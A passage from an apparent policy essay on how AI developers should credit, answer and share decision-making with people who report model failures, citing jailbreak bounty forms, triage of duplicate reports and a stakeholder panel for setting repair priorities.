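Public credit should be optional. All the creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* wanted compensation if companies trained AI on their work, but not all wanted credit, partly because they couldn't control what the model would produce. A parent whose failure report includes a child's medical details may have even more reason to stay anonymous. By contrast, OpenAI's 2022 contest let the company publish a winner's name and entry, or give the name to anyone who asked for the list of winners. A private thank-you would suit most users, but a professional tester might want a named credit to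 show employers.

Most people who report a danger probably care more about whether the developer fixed it than about recognition or payment. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks and promised to contact successful senders within seven days, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. It made no such promise to those whose reports fell short, who may need an explanation most.

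Answering everybody personally would be expensive. At two minutes per reply, a developer that received 100,000 flags a month would need about 20 full-time staff. But staff already group duplicate reports during triage. Once they have linked 60 reports to the same wrong dose, software can message all 60 parents with the correct dose and the date of the fix. For a jailbreak, the message can confirm the fix without explaining how the attack worked.

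Developers could also publish how many reports they receive, how many faults they confirm and how long repairs take. Users could then judge whether reporting is worth two minutes of their time, and companies would find it harder to collect reports they never read.

The developer's strongest duty, and the hardest to meet, is to give contributors a say in what it fixes first. Vincent and colleagues want bargaining to cover money, limits on how companies use data, and what companies must report. Users' representatives could, for example, press a developer to correct the chatbot's errors about children's doses before adjusting its tone. They could also ask it to spend a fixed share of its engineers' time on faults users report.

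A vote among everyone who sends feedback would be a poor way to choose those priorities. The hospital doctor who wrote almost a third of the comments on the AI scribe could have outvoted hundreds of colleagues, and people who might be harmed by a fraud or an overdose would have no vote unless they also used the chatbot. A small panel that included pharmacists, parents and people who don't use the model would represent those people better. The developer would still make the final decision, but it would have to explain to the panel why a known error in a child's dose could wait.
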